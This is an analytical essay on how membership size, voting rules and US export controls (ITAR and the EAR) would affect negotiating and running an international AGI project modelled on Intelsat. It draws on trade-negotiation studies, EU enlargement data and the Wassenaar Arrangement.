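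*Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) found a smaller effect in a sample of 198 trade negotiations after 1990. In its model, each extra member makes talks about 2.2% longer. Talks among thirty members would take 58% longer than talks among nine, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 117%. If nine countries needed two years, thirty would need a little over three.

In the same model, talks take 64% longer when at least one country is signing its first trade agreement, slightly more than the effect of 21 extra members. Every government would be new to a treaty for building AI, though experience with other joint projects might help. Talks between a major economy and weaker partners are about 18% shorter, which fits the idea that a dominant state speeds up negotiations, but the evidence is only suggestive.

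Lechner and Wüthrich also find that democracies usually negotiate faster than autocracies. The advantage disappears once an agreement goes beyond the countries' earlier commitments on about a fifth of its possible provisions. All nine of Forethought's proposed founders are democracies, but almost everything in their treaty would be new.

The number of parties still leaves most of the variation in negotiation time unexplained. The shortest and longest negotiations that Lechner and Wüthrich found each had only two parties. India and Sri Lanka took 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took nearly 14 years.

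Studies of agreements outside trade are less helpful. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) examined 168 agreements on a range of subjects and included the number of parties among the possible causes of delay, but its abstract highlights the effect of who makes the first proposal. When an intergovernmental organisation makes it, talks on security agreements take longer and talks on other subjects are shorter. This offers some support for starting an AI project outside the UN, if governments treat it mainly as a security matter. *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* (Häge) used a computer model of coalition-building. The model predicts that talks take longer with more negotiators and that how far their preferences differ has only a marginal effect, but the negotiators were simulated.

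Mölders's *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (2016) finds that trade agreements that took longer to negotiate tended to be ratified faster. One plausible explanation is that slow talks give governments time to deal with opposition at home. A small group that rushed to agree on a text might therefore lose some of the time it had saved to slower ratification.

The best-known evidence that having more parties makes a treaty take longer comes from nine worldwide rounds of trade talks. Governments held the first eight under GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and the ninth under the body that replaced it, the World Trade Organization (WTO). The figures below are from Moser and Rose.

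| Round | Started | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | Over 123, unfinished in 2012 |

From the Dillon Round onwards, GATT rounds grew longer as the number of participants rose. Moser and Rose write that this happened consistently, but the earlier rounds don't fit the pattern. At Torquay, 38 participants finished in 7 months, while the 26 in the Dillon Round took 22 months. Geneva II also had 26 participants, and it took 16 months.

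The agenda of the trade talks grew along with their membership. The early rounds dealt mainly with tariffs, the Tokyo Round took on other trade barriers, and the Uruguay Round added services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Nine rounds are too few to separate the effect of a longer agenda on negotiating time from the effect of more members. An AI treaty's agenda could easily grow in the same way, because each new member would probably want to add something to it.

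CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, are closer to an AI project because governments founded them to build something together. CERN's founders began serious talks at a UNESCO meeting in December 1951. Two months later, eleven governments signed a provisional agreement that let planning start, and twelve signed the full convention in July 1953. The convention took effect in September 1954. ITER had fewer parties but took much longer. Formal talks on building it began in 2001, and its seven members, one of them the European Union, signed an agreement in November 2006 that took effect in October 2007. The parties were deadlocked for a long time over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan. A dispute between two essential parties can apparently cause more delay than several extra members.

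### Whether an AI project could move as fast

An AI project could copy Intelsat's temporary terms and its easy rule on entry into force, but the balance of power would be harder to copy. In 1964, the United States needed other countries for radio frequencies and ground stations, but not for the satellites. For AI, it now needs chips from TSMC and chip-making machines from ASML. Forethought admits that allies with this much leverage may hold out for a better deal, and that the Intelsat talks were so quick partly because the Europeans were in a weak position.

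Which countries join therefore matters more than how many. Leaving New Zealand out of the nine would probably save little time, because the others could go ahead without it if it refused their terms. The Netherlands could cause a long delay by itself, but it is in the group because the others need ASML.

Blocs would also help less than they did in 1964, when they reduced 17 delegations to five parties with 10 pairs between them. If Germany and the Netherlands negotiated together, Forethought's nine founders would become eight parties with 28 pairs. By this measure, a nine-member AI project would be more complicated to negotiate than the original Intelsat.

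Deferring difficult questions might also be harder. The Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected to be stronger later, but America's AI allies could well expect to be weaker. Forethought notes that the United States might build its own chip industry or eventually own enough chips to develop AGI. In either case, the allies' leverage would be near its peak during the first negotiation, as American leverage was in 1964, so they would have good reason to demand permanent guarantees immediately. The United States might refuse to promise them more influence later if it expected its lead to grow.

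Large potential benefits could make agreement easier or harder. Forethought argues that agreement should be easier when even a small share of the benefits would be worth an enormous amount. Fearon's model gives a reason to doubt this, because each state has a strong incentive to bargain hard over its share if the first treaty might settle who controls AGI for decades.

Military use is another likely source of delay, as it was for Intelsat. In early 1964, the US Defense Department and Comsat discussed sharing a satellite system, with a large part reserved for the military. According to State Department records, Sweden and Austria reportedly said flatly that they couldn't take part in such a system, and a British official reported that the European Conference considered the idea a "political non-starter". Armed forces later set up separate satellite systems. That solution is harder to apply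 to AI, because the same general-purpose model can do both civilian and military work.

Finally, about 18 months passed between the 1962 Act and the Rome meeting. By then, governments had decades of experience with telecommunications, and the United States had paid for much of the early satellite research. Governments have far less experience of developing frontier AI, which private companies lead. The United States might therefore need longer this time to decide what it wants from an international project, however few countries it invites.

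## How size and voting rules affect the cost of each decision

Once a treaty is in force, its members have to choose a company to train the model, agree on safety tests, and decide when to release the model and to whom. They would face these choices again with every new model, so a slow board could soon lose the months saved by a quick negotiation.

### The trade-off behind a voting rule

Buchanan and Tullock set out the standard theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Requiring more members to agree raises decision costs but lowers external costs, which are the losses a member bears when others make a decision against its interests.

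The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* begins with the loosest rule, under which any one member can commit the whole group. If any resident of a town could order repairs to their own street at the town's expense, residents would order far too many, because their neighbours would pay most of each bill. If every resident had to approve every repair, nobody would pay for work they opposed, but one stubborn person could block every repair.

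Suppose K of a group's N members must agree. External costs C(K) fall as K rises and reach zero at K = N, because every member can then veto decisions that would harm it. Decision costs D(K) rise with K. The best rule is the K that minimizes C(K) + D(K).

Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity. Under a looser rule, if one member asks for too much, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity nobody is replaceable, so each member can try to claim the whole gain from the agreement in exchange for its consent. In their later chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20% of nearby property owners can block a change in how someone uses a plot. Getting 80% to consent is much easier than getting everyone to, because an owner who stubbornly refuses compensation may not find enough others to block the change.

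An invented example shows how the best rule depends on the size of the group and on the stakes. Let s be the share of members who must agree, and let each member's total cost be

E(1 − s)² + Ns²,

where E measures how much a bad decision could hurt. The total is lowest at s = E/(E + N).

| Members (N) | Harm from a bad decision (E) | Best share to require | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 80% | 7.2 |
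| 30 | 36 | 55% | 16.4 |
| 9 | 144 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 30 | 144 | 83% | 24.8 |

With E at 36, the larger group does best with a looser rule, but each of its thirty members still bears more than twice the cost that a member of the smaller group does. Loosening the rule from 80% lowers the cost from 20.6 to 16.4, which offsets only part of the increase caused by the group's size.

This formula assumes that decisions cost more in larger groups, so it isn't evidence that they do. Buchanan and Tullock support the assumption mainly with everyday experience of committees. They also expect bargaining to cost more when members differ greatly, because people who know one another well have less reason to be stubborn. A diverse group also faces high external costs, so strict and loose voting rules both work poorly for it, and they advise such groups to do less together. On this reasoning, five close allies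 could run a more ambitious project than five countries with little in common.

A group can use different voting rules for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and a looser rule for routine public services. In an AI project, releasing the model weights would call for a strict rule because nobody can take them back, but a looser rule would be enough for choosing an electricity supplier.

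*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that the sum of the two costs may be lowest under unanimity or with no collective decision at all, and that several different majorities may be equally good. The theory is therefore more useful for comparing two proposed rules than for deriving the ideal one.

### Unanimity in small and large groups

Adding members makes a holdout more likely in every later decision that needs unanimity, just as it does when negotiating a treaty. If each member independently agrees to a proposal with probability 0.95, a group of thirty would pass about a third as many proposals as a group of nine. To pass as many as the group of nine, each of the thirty would have to agree with probability 0.985.

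A two-thirds rule changes the picture. The table gives the chance that a proposal passes when each member has one vote.

| Chance that each member agrees | Rule | 9 members | 30 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Unanimity | 63% | 21% |
| 95% | Two thirds | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | Unanimity | 13% | 0.1% |
| 80% | Two thirds | 91% | 97% |
| 60% | Unanimity | 1% | Almost zero |
| 60% | Two thirds | 48% | 29% |

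Under the two-thirds rule, a proposal with average support above two thirds is slightly more likely to pass in the larger group. The share of members voting yes tends to be closer to the average in a larger group, so a few unexpected refusals matter less. If average support is below two thirds, the same effect makes the larger group more likely to reject the proposal.

Real votes are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of agreement. Allies often share information and interests, so they tend to agree or refuse together. If thirty states voted as six blocs, each with a 95% chance of agreeing, unanimity would succeed 74% of the time. Governments also sound one another out before a vote and drop or rewrite proposals that would fail, so the share of votes that pass overstates how easily states agree. But a veto gives its holder a reason to refuse a proposal it likes, to get something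 in return. The chance of agreement may therefore be lower under unanimity than under a majority rule, even among the same states.

### Voting in Intelsat's first years

Intelsat's interim agreement used weighted voting, with each member's share based on its expected use of the satellites, as estimated from international telephone traffic. The negotiators also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

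Forethought puts the initial US share at 60.1%, but the agreement that the UK Foreign Office published puts it at 61%. States that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. According to Forethought, the US share could therefore never fall below 50.5%. The 61% figure fits this floor better, because 83% of 61% is 50.6%, while 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, which is less than a majority.

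Fourteen kinds of important decision required 12.5% of the votes from other members as well as the American majority. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then make those decisions without any European votes, but only if Canada, Australia and Japan all agreed.

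This time limit dealt with the problem of holdouts. A united Europe could delay a launch for 60 days and use that time to bargain, but it could not block the launch permanently without winning over another ally. An AI project could adopt the same limit, but if a new model appeared every year, 60 days would be a sixth of the time between models.

Enlargement probably weakened the rule. Once newcomers held their full 17%, the United States could in principle get all of the 12.5% it needed from them and ignore every other founder. With more possible partners, it depended less on any one partner's consent. In this case, a larger membership could lower decision costs for the United States and raise external costs for the Europeans.

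In practice, most decisions were unanimous, but the voting rules may still have mattered, because a minority that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand. The United States also had reasons to keep its partners content, including the coming negotiations on a permanent agreement that would reduce its voting power. Unanimity of this sort is much easier to reach than unanimity required by a rule, since the other members can outvote a member when that is easier than meeting its demands.

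### Voting in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's AI project would also tie votes to investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would vote.

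The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone, and nobody could outvote it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as deliberate. Other countries would have real influence over a few decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day. This should make the plan more acceptable in Washington and less bureaucratic.

Letting the United States make ordinary decisions alone also weakens one of the arguments for having few founders. These decisions would be about as easy to make with ninety members as with nine. A larger membership might mean more consultation and more complaints, but the United States would not need to win any more votes. Size would affect decision costs only for major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy a model or release its weights.

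Forethought proposes that major decisions require agreement from members with two thirds of the votes and from two thirds of the founders (six of nine). If all the equity carried votes, the United States, with 52%, would need another 14.7 percentage points from the holders of the other 48%. But companies' shares carry no votes, and Forethought does not explain whether they still count towards the total used to calculate the two thirds. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would vote with their 10%, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

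These details determine whether the two-thirds test restrains the United States. The table assumes that investors have bought the whole 23%, and that the project excludes non-voting shares and rescales the rest to 100%.

| Who holds the 23%, and do good-standing countries vote? | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries; yes | 52% | 14.7 points out of 48 |
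| Countries; no | 57.8% (52/90) | 8 points out of 38 |
| Companies; yes | 67.5% (52/77) | None |
| Companies; no | 77.6% (52/67) | None |

With good-standing countries voting, the United States would pass the two-thirds test by itself if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points. Without those countries' votes, 12 points would be enough. American technology companies could easily be the most eager buyers, so a sale meant to raise money could also give their government control over the major decisions.

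The approval of six founders would then be the only check left in the voting rules, but the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits it. The draft requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include excluding a state that wants to join, choosing the laboratory that builds AGI, and amending the treaty. In the scenario where companies hold the 23%, the United States could make all of these decisions alone. The omission may well be an oversight in an unfinished note, but negotiators who copied the text would remove the allies' main protection.

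The simplest fix is for the treaty to require the founders' approval. The drafters could also count non-voting shares in the total, so that the United States always needed another 14.7 percentage points. But until others invested, this would create the opposite problem. The founders would together hold 67% of the equity, just above the required 66.7%. Major decisions would unintentionally require near-unanimity, because any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block them.

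### Evidence from the European Union

The European Union is the best place to test whether more members mean slower decisions, because it has enlarged several times and records how long its laws take. The European Commission proposes laws, and ministers from the member states decide on them in the Council. For many years, the European Parliament had little involvement. Some proposals need unanimity, while others need a qualified majority, which for decades meant about five sevenths of the weighted votes.

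*In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) examines 1,262 proposals from 1974 to 1995 for European Community directives, which are laws that set goals for every member state. In the 1970s, proposals under majority voting took 74% less time than those under unanimity. The entry of Greece in 1981 and of Spain and Portugal in 1986 had no statistically significant effect on speed under either rule.

In Golub's data, the 1986 enlargement had an estimated effect close to zero on the time taken to reach unanimous decisions. But the standard error implies a 95% range from about 36% less time to 65% more, so the data don't rule out a fairly large delay.

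His figures for the years before those enlargements are more striking, because they show that a body's speed can change about fivefold without any change in membership. The Community had nine members throughout 1974–78, the same number as Forethought's founders, but the median time to adopt a directive fell from 1,177 days for proposals made in 1974 to 236 days for those made in 1978.

Golub attributes much of the later slowdown to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979 and fought a long dispute over the Community budget. Proposals from 1979 onwards took 38% longer under unanimity and 362% longer under majority voting. This estimate covers every proposal made in or after 1979, including those made after she left office, so it may also reflect other changes. Still, the pattern fits the view that one determined opponent can delay a group more than several cooperative new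 members.

In *Too Big to Run?*, Hertz and Leuffen (2011) analysed all directives, regulations and decisions that the European Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006, and found that a larger EU membership slowed law-making. Their earlier paper, *Business as Usual?* (2008), found no significant fall in the number of laws as membership grew. Both results can be true, since a larger Council of the EU could work on more proposals at once and take longer over each.

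Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, criticised the methods of four earlier studies and concluded that enlargement had speeded up the most important types of legislation, while extreme differences between governments had slowed them down. König (2007) found that law-making slowed significantly between 1984 and 1999, even though majority voting helped to speed it up.

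The EU's largest enlargement, in 2004, brought in ten countries at once. More than 60% of the directives proposed after it under the joint procedure with the Parliament became law within two years, compared with slightly under half of those proposed in the decade before. But the Parliament and the Council had also begun to settle more laws at an early stage, which would have shortened the process however many members there were.

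Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, examined 1,124 directives adopted between 1990 and 2019 and found that only the 1995 enlargement, which added Austria, Finland and Sweden, slowed decisions. This counts against Golub's 1999 prediction that those three countries would cause less delay than people expected. They also found that whether the Council voted by unanimity or qualified majority made no difference to speed after 2004. Their sample leaves out proposals that never passed, so it may miss the worst effects of vetoes.

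The studies cover different laws and periods, but they all have trouble separating the effect of enlargement from the effect of new procedures. Better statistics may not solve this, because the EU has enlarged only a few times and often changed its procedures around the same time. The Single European Act, which extended majority voting and gave the Parliament a larger role, took effect about 18 months after Spain and Portugal joined. In Golub's 1999 study, the new parliamentary procedure lengthened decisions by 147%. If an AI project added a second chamber to reassure smaller members, the chamber might slow decisions more than the additional members would.

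Golub suggests that enlargement caused so little delay partly because countries must accept the EU's existing laws before they join. An AI project could likewise require new members to accept its safety rules and security standards first. If it instead admitted a rival that disputed those rules, the EU's record would be a much weaker guide to how quickly the project could make decisions.

The EU has kept changing its voting rules as it has grown. A qualified majority now requires 55% of member states with at least 65% of the population (Ehin 2025, *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*). Like Forethought's double test, this protects both large and small states. The EU still requires unanimity in areas such as foreign policy and taxation. The Centre for European Reform's *Does EU enlargement require voting reform?* warns that a union of 35 or more members could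 face more vetoes in these areas.

### Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is closer to an AI project in subject matter. Its members coordinate national export controls on conventional weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They decide by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, so one state can block a change to the common lists of controlled goods. The arrangement has 42 members and holds one plenary meeting a year, which WorldECR (2024) reported among its main limitations.

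Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used its veto to keep several items off the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. According to the peace-research institute SIPRI, members still agreed on incremental updates. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) confirms that they updated the lists again that year. If each of the 42 members had agreed independently with probability 0.95, any one change would have had a 12% chance of passing. Technical changes evidently get through because nobody has much reason to oppose them, but Russia alone can block contested ones.

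Wassenaar's members can partly avoid the veto because each state writes its own export law. A growing number of governments, and the EU, have adopted controls on items that Russia blocked. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission added chip-making equipment and some advanced computing chips to the EU's list, in an update that included extra commitments member states had accepted within Wassenaar. American and allied officials have also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. That group would still have 41 members, so its supporters evidently think the problem is one country rather than the size of the group.

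Members of an AI project would find a veto harder to get around. Members that wanted tighter export controls could adopt them at home, but members that disagreed about releasing a jointly owned model could not each follow their own policy, because once one of them released the weights, the others could no longer keep them private.

Consensus can also let a few states prevent a group from starting work. In November 2026, a UN weapons conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations on AI weapons after Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the weaker compromise, a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status. Because this next stage also requires consensus, the same governments can delay it too.

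### Fast decisions and weak protection

A body that decides quickly because one state controls it may offer the others little if its decisions go against them. Buchanan and Tullock accept that dictatorship has the lowest decision costs of any rule. The person who expects to be the dictator also expects no external costs, which helps explain why Washington might like a 52% share more than its partners would.

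Whether an ally should accept such terms depends on what would happen otherwise. If the United States would build AGI alone, an ally that stayed out would have no vote on how it was used and might suffer from the results anyway, so even a modest say over major decisions would be an improvement. But under Forethought's proposal, members also pay for the project and agree not to train their own largest models without its approval. A country that could join a serious European alternative would be giving up more, and should want more protection in return.

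Allies would have some protection apart from their votes. Forethought wants half of the project's computing capacity to be outside the United States, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. It would also split the encrypted model weights among the founders, if technically feasible, so that using them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. These measures could restrain an American government that ignored the treaty, which no voting rule can do.

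The shutdown switches would also bring back some of the decision costs that the American majority was meant to remove. If a single founder could shut down the data centres, keeping them running would in effect require unanimity. Any of the other eight governments could then threaten a shutdown to get its way on matters the United States was supposed to decide alone. Requiring several founders to act together would limit such threats but make the switches slower to use in an emergency.

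Requiring six of the nine founders to agree seems to be a less burdensome safeguard. If the United States supports a proposal and each of the other eight founders independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, there is a 94% chance that at least five of them will agree and the proposal will pass. If each has only a 50% chance of agreeing, the proposal has a 36% chance of passing. With thirty founders and the same two-thirds rule, the chances of passing would be 98% and 7%. The larger group would rarely block a proposal with broad support, but it would be much more likely than the group of nine to block one that divided the founders.

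## How ITAR and the EAR restrict shared technical work

Even if every member of an AI project voted to share a piece of American code, an American engineer who showed it to a foreign colleague might still break US law. The two sets of regulations that matter most are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department administers ITAR, which controls weapons and the knowledge needed to make and use them. The Commerce Department administers the EAR, which control goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. Hadshar and MacAskill's concern about legal limits in a larger project rests largely on these rules, but they don't explain how the rules work. Whether their concern is justified depends largely on how many transfers a single permission can cover.

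### What ITAR controls

ITAR applies to everything on the US Munitions List, including technical data about the items listed. The definition in eCFR's *Technical data*, a page of the US government's online edition of federal regulations, covers information needed to design, produce, operate, repair or modify a military item on the list, as well as software directly related to such an item. It excludes scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and anything in the public domain.

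ITAR restricts technical assistance as well as information. eCFR's *Defense service* classifies helping a foreign person to design, test or use a listed item as a defence service. This help needs approval even if it draws only on published information, according to the rules in Lexaris' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*. For example, an American engineer needs permission to help a foreign team apply control theory to a missile, even if the theory comes from a published textbook.

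An American company must register with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls and get its approval before sending a listed item or technical data abroad, unless an exemption applies. A single shipment usually needs a licence. For continuing work, the company submits a technical assistance agreement, which is a contract with its foreign partners that cannot take effect until the Directorate approves it. It must describe the assistance and data as precisely as possible, identify the countries involved and state how long it will last.

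Once the Directorate has approved the agreement, the partners can generally exchange unclassified data within its scope without further applications. They need new approval to widen the scope or extend the term, but they can change a delivery date without it if they file a copy of the change within 30 days. These rules suit a contract for a known aircraft part better than AI research, because researchers can't precisely describe the methods they will use next year.

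Showing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. Under the definitions reproduced by CustomsMobile, the law treats it as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. The official text in GovInfo (2024) includes international organisations among foreign persons, so an international AI project would probably be a foreign person even if it had its headquarters in Washington and the United States held most of its votes.

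American control also continues after the first delivery. Under eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*, a foreign recipient needs the Directorate's written consent to pass an item to anyone, or use it for any purpose, not named in the original licence. ITAR calls this a retransfer if the item stays in the same country and a reexport if it goes to another, and the same consent rule covers both.

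Every technical assistance agreement must also contain a non-transfer clause. The clause covers the American data and any military product the partners make from them, and it remains binding after the agreement ends. If a project used American technical data to build a military AI system, the United States could therefore veto the system's transfer to other countries, whatever the project's voting rules and even if foreign members had done most of the work.

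A joint laboratory would also employ people from many countries. Before August 2011, a foreign company with permission to receive American defence technology needed separate licensing for staff who were dual nationals or third-country citizens. *State Department Issues Final Rule on Dual and Third-Country National Employees* (2011) describes the exemption that replaced this requirement. The current version, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, allows regular employees to receive unclassified data without separate approval if they are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. They must receive it in one of those countries or the United States. They must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement, unless their employer is party to an approved technical assistance agreement.

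South Korea is not on the list, although it is one of Forethought's nine founders. An agreement with a South Korean company would cover its South Korean staff. But a joint laboratory in Germany that hired a South Korean engineer would need some other permission, such as a clause in its agreement that specifically authorises South Korean employees.

A country's own laws may prevent an employer from using the nationality exemption, for example by banning discrimination. As an alternative, the employee can hold a security clearance from the host government, or the employer can screen staff for "substantive contacts" with prohibited countries. These include regular travel, business relationships and keeping a home there. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone under this alternative, but contacts with certain countries create a presumption that the employee might divert the technology. The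 employer must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the Directorate on request.

### What the EAR control

The EAR cover far more items than ITAR does, but many of those items need no licence. According to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the regulations cover almost everything in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain American parts or are made using American technology. Foreign technology that includes controlled American technology is generally exempt if the American portion makes up no more than 25% of the total value. The limit falls to 10% for exports to the most heavily sanctioned countries, and some items are covered however small the American portion is.

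To find out whether it needs a licence, an exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). In 4E001, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence.

The exporter then checks the destination. Commerce sorts countries into groups, and a country can belong to several. Group A:5 contains close American partners, including the eight countries that would join the United States as founders of Intelsat for AGI. Group D:5 contains countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. An item may need no licence for export to one group, while Commerce would almost certainly refuse a licence to export it to another. The buyer and the intended use can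 also trigger a licence requirement.

Section 734.13 of the EAR has its own deemed-export rule. It covers the release of technology or source code (the version that programmers write and can read) to a foreign person in the United States, but not object code (the compiled form that a computer runs). A release can happen through a conversation, an email or an inspection that reveals the technology. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that US permanent residents, refugees and people with political asylum do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

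According to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its staff, only a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency counts under the EAR, while every citizenship the person has held counts under ITAR. A university may therefore need a licence for a researcher under one set of rules but not the other.

Showing controlled technology to a third-country national abroad can be a deemed reexport under the EAR, but the exemptions are broad. An authorised foreign employer can usually share it with regular employees who are nationals only of Group A:5 countries, if the sharing takes place in those countries or the United States. Other staff can qualify through a host government's security clearance or a screening process much like ITAR's.

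Two further exclusions protect open science. The EAR do not apply to unclassified technology or software published without restrictions on passing it on, with exceptions for some encryption software and firearm designs. They also exclude the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend and are free to publish. Researchers lose this exclusion if they accept restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. The research exclusion covers only results, so a laboratory may still need a licence to give its researchers controlled code to work with.

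ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research is narrower than the EAR's, because it covers only work at accredited American institutions of higher learning. Neither exclusion would help a frontier AI project much if it kept its methods and model weights secret. Publishing the weights would remove most of the difficulty under the EAR, but countries would then have much less reason to join.

### When an AI project would fall under each regime

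A general-purpose model would most likely fall under the EAR. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published in 2026, argues that giving a foreign person access to model weights is probably a release of technology. Letting that person query the model is probably not a release, because they never see the weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

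On this reading, how a project gives its members access matters more than how many members it has. A project that kept the weights on computers in the United States and answered requests from thirty countries might export nothing, while one that gave copies to government agencies in eight allied countries would make eight exports.

Even those eight might not need licences under the ordinary rules. A Biden administration rule would have added an entry for model weights to the Commerce Control List, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models. A project could therefore start with few legal barriers and suddenly face new ones.

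Military work could bring a model under ITAR in several ways, most obviously if developers adapted it for a weapon, for example by training it further to guide an interceptor missile. The adapted software would probably be directly related to a defence article, and so count as technical data. ITAR also has a broad test for software "specially designed" for use with a military item. The test excludes software that developers made for general use, or for both military and civil products, if documents from the time of development prove this. An AI project's lawyers would therefore want a clear record of the model's civilian purposes from the beginning.

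ITAR can apply to technical assistance even if nobody changes the model. If an American engineer helped the Dutch navy connect an ordinary commercial model to a ship's missile system, the help would probably be a defence service. If the US government classified the model weights, they would probably fall under ITAR too, because the munitions list has a category for classified articles not listed elsewhere on it.

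A single laboratory could easily have to follow both regimes. Items that ITAR exclusively controls are outside the EAR, but a model could fall under one regime and a military version of it under the other. The State Department can include some EAR items on an ITAR licence if the recipient will use them with a defence article. This saves the laboratory a separate application, but it must still follow two sets of rules on who may see what.

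### One engineer in a joint laboratory

Suppose the project runs a laboratory in Germany. An engineer there was born in China, lost her Chinese citizenship when she became Dutch, and is on assignment from her employer, a Japanese company. She needs to read training code from the United States.

If the code falls under the EAR, sending it to the laboratory is an export to Germany, and showing it to her there is a deemed reexport to the Netherlands. Her former citizenship makes no difference. The code's classification determines whether a licence is required for each country. If one is required for both, the laboratory needs a licence to receive the code but may not need another for her, because the Netherlands is in Group A:5.

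Her job with the Japanese company could cause more trouble than her birth in China. The exemption covers an employer's regular staff, which includes a contract worker only if she works full time and exclusively for the laboratory, under its direction and on a long-term basis. She does not qualify if she spends every Friday working for the company in Japan. That company could get its own authorisation to receive the code and treat her as its employee, but then it would have to meet the conditions too.

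If developers have adapted the code for a weapon, ITAR applies instead. The American supplier needs an approved agreement with the laboratory, and probably with the Japanese company, before she can start. Showing her the code is a reexport to both the Netherlands and China, and ITAR prohibits nearly all exports to China. She may still qualify for the employee exemption, because she now holds only Dutch nationality. But the deemed-reexport rule counts past citizenships, so a cautious employer would probably ask the Directorate first.

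| Step | Under the EAR | Under ITAR | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the code to the German laboratory | Licence only if its classification requires one for Germany | Approved agreement or licence | Nobody at the laboratory can use the code |
| Show it to the engineer | Counts as a reexport to the Netherlands; often exempt | Counts as a reexport to the Netherlands and China; exempt only if she meets the employee rules | She cannot work on it, but her colleagues can |
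| Have an American help her adapt it | Permission only if the help reveals controlled technology | Approval for a defence service | The American has to stop, even if the information is public |
| Copy it to her employer in Japan | Licence only if its classification requires one for Japan | US consent, unless the agreement already gives it | The copy stays at the laboratory |

Only a refusal at the first step stops the whole laboratory, but excluding one engineer can disrupt a small team. Conversations can also release technology, so the excluded engineer would have to leave meetings where colleagues discussed the code. The laboratory would need separate folders, and perhaps separate rooms, for work she was not allowed to see.

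She might find it easier to do the military work in Germany than in the United States. If an American company hired her directly for a site in California, showing her the technical data would be a deemed export to the Netherlands and China. The employee exemption would not apply, because it covers only the staff of foreign organisations. The company would need permission from the State Department, which would probably refuse. If she became a permanent resident of the United States, she would no longer be a foreign person under either regime.

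### How the burden grows with membership

When one member state exports the technology, the burden of authorising it grows in direct proportion to the number of partners, because each partner adds one flow to authorise. A project with n members has n − 1 flows, so nine members mean 8 flows and thirty mean 29.

The number of flows that need approval grows much faster if the exporting state also has to approve each onward transfer. With nine members, each of the eight partners might want to pass American technology to the seven others, which adds 56 flows and brings the total to 64. For n members the total is (n − 1)², so thirty members would have 841.

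Other members also control exports of their own technology. By September 2024, for instance, Japan and the Netherlands had both put advanced chip-making equipment on their control lists for exports to all regions. If every member had to authorise its own exports to each of the others, a project with n members would have n(n − 1) flows to authorise.

| How the members authorise transfers | Formula | 9 members | 30 members |
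|---|---|---|---|
| The US authorises each partner | n − 1 | 8 | 29 |
| The US also authorises each onward transfer | (n − 1)² | 64 | 841 |
| Every member authorises each of the others | n(n − 1) | 72 | 870 |
| Every member issues one general licence | n | 9 | 30 |
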